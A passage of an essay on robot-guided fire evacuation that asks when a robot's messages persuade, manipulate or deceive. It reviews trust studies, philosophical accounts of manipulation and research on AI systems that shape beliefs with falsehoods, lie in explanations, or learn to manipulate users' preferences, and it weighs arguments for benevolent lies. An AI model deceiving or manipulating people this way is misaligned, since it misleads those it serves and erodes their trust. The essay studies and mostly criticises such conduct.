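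Luebbers and colleagues recommend that a robot state payoffs when it is highly competent, when the person is not, or when a decision is urgent, and that it give evidence when the person is likely to judge well. They acknowledge that payoffs leave "little room to think critically", and that players would probably have done much worse with incompetent drones, so the payoff message worked well here because the advice was good. A designer who only maximised compliance would choose payoffs, the reason that people are least able to examine. For the visitor, the payoff would be "You are much more likely to get out alive by the south exit", and the evidence would be the location of the fire.

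### Reasons during an evacuation

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested the effect of a robot's explanations in a simulated office. The robot first led each participant to a meeting room by an obviously bad route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles. An emergency then began, and the robot pointed in the opposite direction to a running crowd.

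In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, 12% of people followed a silent robot. In the later experiment, 22% followed when the robot asked "would you like to follow me?" When it added "because I am a robot", which is no reason to follow it, 25% did. The figure was 32% with "because I am an emergency robot" and 44% with "because I know the closest exit". About 60 people saw each message.

Nayyar and colleagues conclude in their summary that explanations work even when they are uninformative, but their evidence for this is weak. The empty reason did not do significantly better than the plain request or even silence. Only the last two messages clearly did better than silence, and only the one about the exit clearly did better than the plain request, so the content seems to have mattered. This most successful reason was, strictly speaking, false, because the two exits were equally far away,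 and it came from a robot that had just navigated badly. The experiment was not designed to test false reasons and did not compare this one with an equally appealing true one, but Nayyar and colleagues do warn that empty or incorrect explanations may influence people.

They also tested a five-sentence explanation. It persuaded no more people than the single sentence about the closest exit (39% versus 42%) and added about seven seconds to the evacuation, which is a long delay when the visitor will reach the corridor in less than a minute.

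These percentages may not hold in a real building. In a physical experiment with 112 people, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning, and about 95% followed the robot (*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*).

Reasons may also have a delayed effect. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through. Half the players saw only "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell immediately from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game it had recovered to 7.89 among players given the reason, but only to 6.21 among the others. The visitor may meet the robot once, for thirty seconds, which might be too short for the reason to have this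 effect. The players could not see the person the robot was helping, so an invented excuse might have restored their trust just as well.

### When the advice is wrong

Besides inventing facts, a language model may give a fluent but inaccurate account of how the robot reached its decision, as *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), language-model explanations of technical charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. People who feel more understanding and trust do not necessarily make better decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding language-model analysis to another AI system's predictions about income and reoffending did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions or their reliance on the system.

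Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They showed 125 people answers to maths and science exam problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, they accepted 75% and 58%. With arguments both for and against it, they accepted 68% and 47%.

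Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. This is a little too harsh, since in their data acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the one-sided explanations did not help people reject wrong answers, and only the two-sided explanations made them noticeably more likely to do so.

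A robot could easily do the same: "Take the south exit. It is farther and has stairs, but the north corridor is on fire." A visitor whose colleague uses a wheelchair would immediately know that the advice does not suit them both.

Expertise gives only limited protection against wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made tutoring decisions with help from an AI system. When the system gave a wrong answer without explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and lay people 76%. When it included written reasoning with the answer, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

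These were desk tasks that involved no fire or robot. None of the robot studies ran the corresponding test, which would give one group a true reason and another an equally persuasive false one, and let both see evidence that would expose the lie.

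## What separates persuasion from manipulation?

A robot can get the visitor to turn around and still wrong her by how it does so. How often a message works is weak evidence of whether it treats people fairly. Persuasion steers a person with reasons or evidence that she can weigh and reject. Manipulation steers her by a method that itself wrongs her, and philosophers disagree about which methods do so.

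The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, is a good guide to the debate. It separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" would not help us judge the robot in the hall, even though it would answer both questions at once. To show that the robot's lie was wrongful, we would still have to identify what made it wrongful.

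### The main accounts and their counterexamples

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad, depending on how literally the definition is read. Read literally, it fits hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as films portray it, where a flashed message makes people buy a drink without thinking. But it excludes most ordinary manipulation, such as a friend sulking until he gets his way, which leaves the other person's reasoning intact. If the definition instead covers any non-rational influence, it wrongly includes wearing a suit to an interview, and showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does when they learn nothing new from them.

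Massimo Renzo's version, from 2025, avoids both faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The last clause covers benevolent lies. The fire gives the visitor an excellent reason to go south, but she goes because she was told, falsely, that the north exit does not open. Noggle replies that there are many kinds of reason, and accounts like this have to specify which they mean. If a robot frightens the visitor who is going back for her colleague into leaving, it helps her respond to reasons of safety but hinders her in responding to reasons of loyalty, so whether it manipulates her depends on which kind the account means.

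Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treated manipulation as a kind of trickery. He held that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. For example, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make them fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he gives Othello a false belief about his wife and makes him unjustifiably jealous. Deception is therefore one form of manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this view "influencer-centered" because it depends on whether the manipulator regards the belief or feeling as faulty. Other philosophers require the belief or feeling to actually be faulty. On their view, a robot that passes on a wrong sensor reading in good faith might count as manipulating the visitor, which seems harsh for an honest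 mistake.

Nagging is a problem for the trickery account, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times deceives nobody. To cover such cases, other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it despite still having doubts. However, misdirection puts no pressure on anyone, so most defenders of this account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. They then have to explain what pressure and trickery have in common. Noggle's 2025 answer is that both lead people into mistakes. Trickery causes a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure causes a person to act against their own better judgement. But a parent who buys the phone may not be acting against their better judgement,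 since stopping the requests is a fairly good reason to buy it.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation is hidden influence, which works on a person in a way she is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Persuasion appeals openly to her power to decide, and coercion restricts the options she can accept, whereas a manipulator exploits a weakness in how she decides. In one of their examples, the ride-hailing company Uber told drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of making $330. The message could be true, but it worked because people dislike stopping just short of a target, even an arbitrary one.

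This definition is still used for AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface for exposing manipulation by chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. Oddly, even an outright lie about the north exit would not qualify in the fire example, because the visitor can guess that the robot's objective is to get her out alive.

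Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the secrecy requirement, using counterexamples from other philosophers. In Anne Barnhill's example, a father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. In Moti Gorin's, a man who wants a promotion openly sets out to make his rival, a recovering alcoholic, drink again. Klenk also explains that secrecy seemed necessary to distinguish manipulation from both acceptable influence and coercion. If an influence is open and the person goes along willingly, it is hard to see what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion.

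Klenk's solution is that a manipulator aims at an effect and does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the person. He first called this "carelessness", but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. The account suits machines, since it requires neither secrecy nor malice. But it seems too broad. Someone who shouts to stop a stranger from stepping in front of a bus probably gives no thought to whether the shout reveals a reason, yet few people would call the shout manipulative.

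After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that acts are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear cases, and that in all of them we see one person operating another like a mechanism. In *Manipulation*, published the same year, Sunstein also doubts that one definition will cover every case. He offers two quite different accounts, and in his opening chapter he says only that they cover a set of important cases. His test cases include a beach hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 in fees, a father who reminds his grown-up child of the years he spent raising him, and a government that requires frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Sunstein's purpose is partly legal. He proposes a right against manipulation, which needs only a definition that picks out the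 practices governments should regulate.

Barnhill gives more practical advice, which is to find the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. Robot designers could probably use this advice now. They can make a program like SPEAR penalize false beliefs, but nobody knows how to make one penalize manipulativeness.

### Always wrong, or wrong by default?

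One can accept any of these accounts without holding that manipulation is always wrong, and few philosophers think it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would say he did the right thing.

There are two ways to explain this. Manipulation may always be a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. The interrogator has then done something bad for the sake of something much more important. Or there may be only a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel completely. For example, a footballer who feints to the left tricks the defender, but nobody thinks he needs an excuse. Marcia Baron combines the two views: some manipulation is not wrong at all, and the rest is wrong but can be justified. Sunstein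 likewise holds that a manipulative act might be good, for example when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, though he applies the word to the many small ways people put each other at ease.

The encyclopedia suggests three considerations that could outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone: the lives at stake, perhaps the evil of what the person is trying to do, and the lack of any less wrongful means. The visitor isn't trying to do anything evil, so the robot can justify a lie only if her life is at stake and no less wrongful means would work. If a true statement would have turned her around in time, saving her life can't justify the lie, because the truth would have saved her too. A robot that predicts the effect of each message can check this before it speaks.

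How much good it takes to outweigh the wrong of manipulation depends on what makes it wrong. Susser and colleagues think manipulation is wrong because it undermines a person's autonomy, and they would tolerate more of it in shopping than in politics. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because the mistakes it causes are bad, which would make a lie that sends the visitor to the right exit only a small wrong. Critics answer that people experience manipulation as a violation, however small the mistake. Claudia Mills objects to the manipulator's attitude to reasons, since he uses them as "causal levers" and would happily replace them with bad ones. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, and her view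 bears most directly on teams. If teammates owe each other critical information, as the National Academies committee holds, then a robot that calls itself the visitor's teammate and misleads her does something worse than a stranger who misleads her.

### What can an optimiser intend?

Many of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions, but a program that selects messages by their effect may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four features of manipulation that researchers could measure.

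- **Incentive:** a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training.
- **Intent:** a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** this is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
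- **Harm:** on one definition they discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it.

They do not combine the four into a finished definition, because each has its own difficulty. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but a definition without it would also include a system that performs a covert and harmful act once while exploring at random. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in people are bad, and that quickly becomes political.

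Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, a person who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Barnhill's guilt trip is difficult to fit into this view. The daughter knows what her father is doing and gives in, but it is hard to say that he persuaded or coerced her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses the same framework, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

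Intent is fairly easy to establish for SPEAR. Carroll and colleagues describe a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to turn out better. SPEAR has other phrases available and picks the one with the lowest cost, so in this limited sense the robot intends the visitor to turn round.

It is less clear that SPEAR intends her to believe anything false, such as that the whole centre hallway is burning. A definition by Ashton, one of the co-authors, adds that an intended result must benefit the system, and this false belief doesn't benefit SPEAR because the accurate phrase would also have turned her round. We can test any message by asking whether it would still have worked if she had come away with only true beliefs. The overstatement passes this test, but the lie about the north exit fails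 because it works only if she believes something untrue.

That is a better excuse for the program than for its designers, who knew that its descriptions could be inaccurate and did not penalize inaccuracy. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety whatever we say about a system's intent. Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, which fits the designers well. If they penalized false descriptions, they would no longer be reckless, even if the robot in some building went on saying exactly the same thing. So one robot's sentence could be manipulative and another robot's identical sentence innocent. We already judge people this way, for instance when a friend and a salesman pay us the same compliment.

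The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that makes no predictions, but tries out variations of a website and keeps those that increase purchases or votes for a candidate. It could end up with tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. We could say that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it manipulates in a looser sense. We could also trace the fault to a lack of care, in the system or in the people who built it, about how the influence works. This last answer is probably the most useful, because a designer can add that care.

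### The accounts applied to the fire scene

The table applies five of the accounts to the ten ways of turning the visitor round. "Yes" marks a way that would probably be manipulation under that account. The first column uses Renzo's version of the reason account. The answers in the last column depend on whether a robot that cared about showing the visitor reasons would have chosen something else, and "perhaps" means that a shortage of time could explain the choice.

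| Means | Subverts reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise information | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bare warning | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Order | No | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Persuasive appeal | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nudge | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Silence about something upsetting | No | Perhaps | No | Yes | Perhaps |
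| Overstatement | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threat | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blocked door | No | No | No | No | No |

The verdict is nearly unanimous only for the lie. The persuasive appeal does badly in the last column because "Please think of the people waiting for you at home" takes longer to say than "There is a fire", so a lack of time can't justify failing to mention the fire.

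Kligman and Culver, two defenders of the pressure account, reserve the word "coercion" for incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Someone who came for one meeting may not care much about losing her access to the building, so for her the threat is pressure rather than coercion.

Blocking the door isn't manipulation under any of the accounts, though it restricts the visitor more than anything else on the list. Manipulation works through a person's decision, and with the door blocked, she has no decision to make about the north corridor. A robot can therefore treat her badly without manipulating her.

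Some philosophers extend the word "manipulation" to rearranging a situation. In a case from Joel Rudinow, a man fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. The police officer who brings him in believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. A robot could do the same to the visitor by sending the building a false smoke alarm, so that the fire doors shut in front of her. She would believe nothing false about the doors, but the robot would have deceived the building's operator.

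### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose the robot tells the visitor, truthfully, "Two people have terrible burns from that corridor." This gives her evidence, but it works largely through fear. If any non-rational influence is manipulative, then so is this sentence. On the hidden-influence account it is not, because she can see that the robot is trying to frighten her. On the trickery account, the answer depends on whether the fear suits the situation, which seems the right test. Fear suits a burning corridor, but if the fire were out and the only danger left were a wet floor, the same true sentence would cause far more fear than the danger warranted. Accurate words can also frighten or reassure people through framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. A robot that picks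 whichever figure works is exploiting this effect, even though it never says anything false.

An order given in a commanding voice, such as "Turn round and go to the south exit", is plainly an order and contains nothing untrue. It might still count as manipulation on the pressure account, for the same reason as the case of the doctor whose patient finds him awkward to refuse. On the trickery account, it would count only if the voice suggested an authority that the robot lacks, such as that of a fire officer. The visitor may also respond to the tone more than she realises, which would make the hidden-influence account relevant. Much depends on whether someone with the right to give orders in the building has passed that right to the robot. If they have, the voice accurately reflects her situation; otherwise it is a bluff, though a passer-by might try the same thing in a fire without much criticism.

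The hardest case is a true fact that the robot selects only because it will work. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells her about recent plane crashes. The crashes all happened, but together they suggest that flying is more dangerous than it is. In the fire, the robot might say "Someone was hurt in the north corridor this morning", when that person had slipped on a wet floor hours before the fire started. The visitor would take it as news about the fire, so the message is manipulative under the trickery account even though it is true.

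But suppose the robot says "There is a fire near Conference Room 3" only because its simulation predicts that the visitor will then turn round. Klenk's account seems to make this manipulative, since the robot would have said anything else that had the same effect. Yet the visitor gets the fact she needs. It would be strange for her to complain about being told it, though she could reasonably complain about the design of a robot that was honest only by coincidence.

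A better test for a selected fact is whether it would still persuade the visitor if she knew what the robot had left out. The fact about the fire passes because nothing else the robot knows makes the corridor safe. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, the winning selection of facts fails because the target would have chosen differently with all the facts. The robot's advice would also fail if it mentioned the fire but not the stairs on the southern route, when the robot knew that the visitor's colleague uses a wheelchair.

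### Does a good outcome make a difference?

Some definitions of manipulation imply that a visitor who escapes because of a lie was not manipulated. If manipulation requires harm, and harm means leaving a person worse off than she would otherwise have been, then none of the ten means is manipulative when it saves her. Barnhill's definition also refers to the person's interests. It covers influences that make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short in ways that typically do not serve her interests, or probably do not in the present context.

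But the robot has to speak before anyone knows how things will turn out. Suppose it lies about the north exit, and a minute later smoke unexpectedly fills the southern stairs. It would be odd if the smoke turned an innocent message into a manipulative one, when the words and the way they influenced her were the same. A defender could answer that only the expected outcome counts. This removes luck, but we can still learn from the expected outcome only whether the lie was worth telling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people keep arguing about whether paternalistic nudges are manipulative even after the nudges are shown to be beneficial.

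The encyclopedia also describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The outcome is good and is the one she had chosen, but most of us would still think it better if he had helped her another way. We would have no reason to regret his method if a good outcome stopped it from being manipulation.

A person's own approval often cannot settle whether they were persuaded or manipulated. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why with an example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well. Alice ends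 up eating badly and is entirely content with the assistant, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

In their numerical version, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 points by his original values, but it converts him, and each later exposure is worth +100 by his new values. The total after three exposures is 100 points, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. He will be glad that it did, but his approval is not evidence in the system's favour, because the system produced it.

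The visitor's thanks are better evidence than Bob's because she wanted to stay alive before the robot spoke, and she can find out afterwards that the fire was real. The visitor who was looking for her colleague might judge the same lie very differently, based on values she too held all along. But even a visitor's sincere thanks may only show that she forgives the robot. The robot still got her out by lying, even though saving her life can justify the lie if nothing more honest would have worked.

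### Should robots nudge people?

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any, so it is one of the gentlest means on the list and one of the least transparent. The debate about nudging in robotics started when Borenstein and Arkin (2015) asked, in *Robotic Nudges*, whether designers should let companion robots nudge their owners towards being "more ethical". They used the political philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice to illustrate how a robot might encourage people to treat others more justly. In an interview with Inverse, Arkin described a nudge as an attempt to guide behaviour without laws or regulations. He also recalled his work for Sony on the robot dog Aibo, which aimed to create a strong emotional bond between the robot and its owner.

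*Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) defends a form of nudging that is easier to reconcile with respect for a person's reasoning. The robot nudges people towards contemplative exercises from Stoic philosophy, which are supposed to make them more concerned for others and less parochial over time. The nudge may not give people a reason, but the exercises it leads to involve examining their reasons.

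Nudges by robots can also work without any reflection. Hang, Ono and Yamada (2021), in *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism*, showed 136 people a video of animated robots in which one robot shared its battery power with another that had run out. People tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, so the researchers put the generous act last for some viewers and first for others. They then asked how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen each viewer would give to the robot that had run out of power. Viewers gave an average of about 512 yen when the generous act came last and 409 yen when it came first. A second nudge, which added a scene of selfish behaviour for contrast, made no clear difference. The effect of scene order was modest, but the order gave nobody a better reason to be generous, which is what worries the critics of nudging.

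Defenders of nudges often reply that some influence is unavoidable. A robot has to stand somewhere and speak in some tone of voice, and either may affect what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who cannot help bumping into other passengers. He uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Being unable to avoid bumping into people does not entitle him to push someone deliberately.

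Critics also argue that robots are a special case. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) write in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that social robots trigger people's instincts for dealing with living things, and that people may be unable to resist even when they know how the robot works. They cite a robot that got people to help it nearly 30% longer by using a script that matched their cultural background. Influence between people usually runs both ways. A salesman may end up feeling sorry for a customer, for example, whereas a robot can trigger such feelings without having any. A robot's body can also limit what people can do, for instance if it can hand over an object but not take it back.

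Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, add that a robot that changes what people do may also change what they want, since preferences often form after behaviour. They cite evidence that people respond more strongly to robots than to screens, including a study in which people were more likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a tablet. They go too far in concluding that any change in behaviour caused by a robot leads to new preferences, since the visitor who takes the south exit once is unlikely to start preferring it. The worry makes more sense for a companion robot that lives with someone for years and makes them easier to predict. Calboli (2022) raises the question of transparency and argues that its ethical issues have received too little attention when a robot does the nudging.

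These objections weigh more heavily against the companion robot than against the lights in the hall. The companion would steer its owner towards somebody else's idea of justice, perhaps for years, and through an affection that it cannot return. The lights serve an aim the visitor already has. Their influence may not even be hidden, because people know from cinemas and aeroplanes that a lit path leads to an exit, so the lights work much like a sign. The dimmed corridor is harder to defend, because if her colleague is still in there, the robot has made him more difficult to find.

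## May a robot mislead people for their own good?

A robot can mislead people even when its designers meant well and gave it the right goal. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, trace the problem to ordinary teamwork. A robot that can model its teammate's beliefs and is looking for the most efficient way to finish a task will sometimes find that a falsehood is quicker than the truth. They distinguish this from the value alignment problem, in which a machine does harm because people misstated what they wanted or the machine misunderstood it. In their examples, the team's goal is correct and the falsehood serves it. Chakraborti had developed the algorithms as a graduate student, and they needed only slight changes to produce deception.

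### Three tricks in a search for survivors

In each example, two teammates are searching one floor of a building for victims after an earthquake, and they can exchange only short messages.

A searcher doesn't know where his partner is heading. He tells her that a certain area "is already explored and is all clear", which is untrue, so she goes to the other side of the floor. This divides the work without any discussion. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this belief shaping, because the searcher plans to change what his partner believes rather than anything in the building. He could have sent an honest message, but it would have been longer. The lie is also risky, because if he never reaches the area he called clear, she has no reason to look for victims there.

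The second case is a white lie in an explanation. The partner asks why the searcher is taking a roundabout route when her map shows a direct way through a door on the left. Rubble has blocked the way in several places, and he would have to list them all before his route made sense to her. If he falsely says that the door is blocked, she is satisfied at once. A robot can produce the same kind of lie with an algorithm that changes a person's picture of the situation until the robot's plan looks sensible to her. Normally the algorithm may add only facts that the robot believes. Without that constraint, it can also use falsehoods to find a shorter explanation.

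In the last case, nobody says anything. The searcher needs to get into the left-hand part of the floor but has no key to the door. He blocks his partner's path on the right so she has to unlock the door, and he follows her through. She takes a longer route and doesn't know he arranged it.

None of these tricks is for the good of the person deceived. Two of them save the team time, and the third helps the searcher at his partner's expense. In the burning building, a lie about the north exit would at least help the visitor who was told it.

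### What people thought of the tricks

Chakraborti and Kambhampati put the three cases to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of these, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each trick was fine, given that it helped the team, then rated it again assuming the teammate would probably find out.

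People split into two camps, for and against. They judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, but they were more comfortable with misleading a robot. For example, about 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of the white lie. When people learned that the teammate would find out, approval of the blocked path fell, and so did approval of the white lie unless the teammate was a robot. Neither discovery nor the kind of teammate made much difference to approval of belief shaping.

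The survey also included a true explanation, that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map. The searcher hadn't thought of this when he planned his route, but it explained the route well. Only 15% of respondents with a human teammate objected. So most people seem to accept a summary that leaves out how the decision was made, as long as it is true.

We can't conclude from these answers that misleading a teammate is acceptable. The questions stated that the falsehood improved the team's performance, so people were judging lies that were certain to work. The question about the blocked path also asked whether it was fine to give "this untrue information", although the searcher had given none. Above all, nobody answered as the person deceived, and people's answers can depend on whether they would bear the consequences themselves. In the Moral Machine project, an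 online survey about self-driving cars, people generally wanted cars to sacrifice a passenger if that saved more pedestrians, but they wanted this more for other people's cars than for their own (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018, *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*). Yu and colleagues add that people's stated preferences often don't match what they do.

The drop in approval is the most informative result. Someone who approves of a lie only while it stays secret probably suspects that the teammate would object, and anyone defending the lie has to answer that objection.

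### The case for a kind lie

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell defended robot deception in a 2017 book chapter on white lies. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* that the argument distinguishes standing norms, such as honesty, which normally govern what we do, from superseding norms, which take priority over them in a particular case. For instance, someone might praise a depressed friend's bad haircut because supporting the friend matters more at that moment. On this view, whether a deception is right or wrong depends on the goal behind it. A robot that could never deceive would have to put honesty first even when something more important was at stake.

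Many people accept this reasoning in a sympathetic case. Rosero and colleagues asked 169 people about a home robot that looks after Maria, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Maria asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot says he will be home soon. On a scale from −100 to 100, people gave this lie an average approval of 22.7, though opinions varied widely. Most justified it as sparing Maria's feelings or preventing harm, and only ten said that nothing could justify it. Other participants read about a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest in a rented house, and their average rating was −74.6.

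But Maria can't act on the truth. If the robot tells her that her husband is dead, she will grieve, forget and ask again. The visitor can act on the truth about the fire within seconds, so people who approve of lying to Maria needn't approve of lying to the visitor.

There is also some evidence that deception can achieve good results. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues cite a rehabilitation system that showed patients less effort than they were making. The patients tried harder and recovered better. They also cite an experiment in which an artificial adviser that displayed more confidence than it had led its human partners to make better decisions. Arkin, in *Misdirection in Robot Teams*, lists further examples, including a deceptive robot assistant that helped children learn, and his own group has studied deception that supports people in distress. He argues that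 deception has a place between people and robots because it plays a significant part in dealings between people. That argument is weak as it stands, because bullying also plays a part in dealings between people. Much of his research also concerns opponents who don't expect the truth, such as a rival team misled by a feint.

Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, tried to measure how often a well-meant falsehood would help in traffic. They modelled 484 encounters between a self-driving car going straight on and a human driver turning left across its path. The car could use an external display to announce its true intention or a false one, for example by saying it would go first and then giving way. Successful deception made the encounter safer in 40 cases, or about 8%. They counted a deception as successful only if the encounter ended as the car had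 planned, so the 40 cases exclude drivers who misread the false signal. A car would have to identify the right cases in advance and correctly predict how the driver would react.

### What doctors used to think

Chakraborti and Kambhampati turn for guidance to doctors, who have long argued about kind lies. The Hippocratic *Decorum*, an ancient Greek text on how physicians should behave, recommends "concealing most things from the patient" and revealing nothing about the patient's condition, on the grounds that many patients have got worse after hearing the truth. In the nineteenth century, the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient has no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag, and should get "just so much as is good for him."

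The comparison with a robot is fairly close. The doctor has more information than the patient, as the robot has more than the visitor, and fears that sharing it will do harm. Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that their own examples are similarly patronising. They ask whether people should accept such a role with machines, as they do with their doctors.

Support for deception in medicine has fallen sharply among both doctors and patients, and the law has also moved towards disclosure. In *Chester v Afshar*, a British case from 2004, a surgeon was liable because he hadn't warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient didn't have to prove that she would never have had the operation if warned. She had a right to the information even if it wouldn't have changed her final decision. By that standard, a robot's lie isn't excused just because the visitor would have gone south anyway.

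Placebos are the best medical argument for deception, since they have no known clinical effect but patients often feel better after taking them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati report three conditions for the rare cases in which a doctor may prescribe one. The illness must respond well to placebos, the alternatives must be ineffective or risky, and the patient must have a strong need for some prescription. A lie to the visitor would easily meet the third condition, but it would fail the second whenever a true report would also make her turn back. To meet the first, the robot would need evidence that this kind of lie works on people in fires, which nobody has collected.

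### What a lie costs later

The placebo also shows why the benefits of lying may not last. It works only if patients trust doctors, and they trust doctors less as they learn that doctors give placebos. The philosopher Sissela Bok called this cumulative harm. Each lie may look harmless on its own, but the practice of lying destroys the trust that every lie depends on. Suppose the robot tells the visitor that the north exit does not open, and the next day she sees people using it and tells her colleagues. At the next alarm the exit really is jammed, but some of them ignore the robot's warning and try it anyway.

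A planner that evaluates one fire at a time leaves out that harm, which software spreads further than a human liar could. The same program may run in hundreds of buildings, and a news report about one lie would give people in all of them a reason for doubt. Anthropic makes a similar argument in the document that sets out how its language model Claude should behave. According to the passages quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), many people think it fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind." One reason is that Claude's position and influence in society differ from any human's.

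Cruz and colleagues report that in most experimental studies, people who realised that a robot had deceived them thought worse of it, trusted it less and were less willing to interact with it again. One study found no such effect. In another, trust fell when a robot merely suggested that it could lie. The studies that found benefits, such as the one on rehabilitation, measured them while people were still unaware of the deception. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of 16 experiments by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), found mixed effects, from lower trust to better engagement and performance. The review is more informative than surveys about imaginary robots because it included only studies that measured the people who had themselves been deceived.

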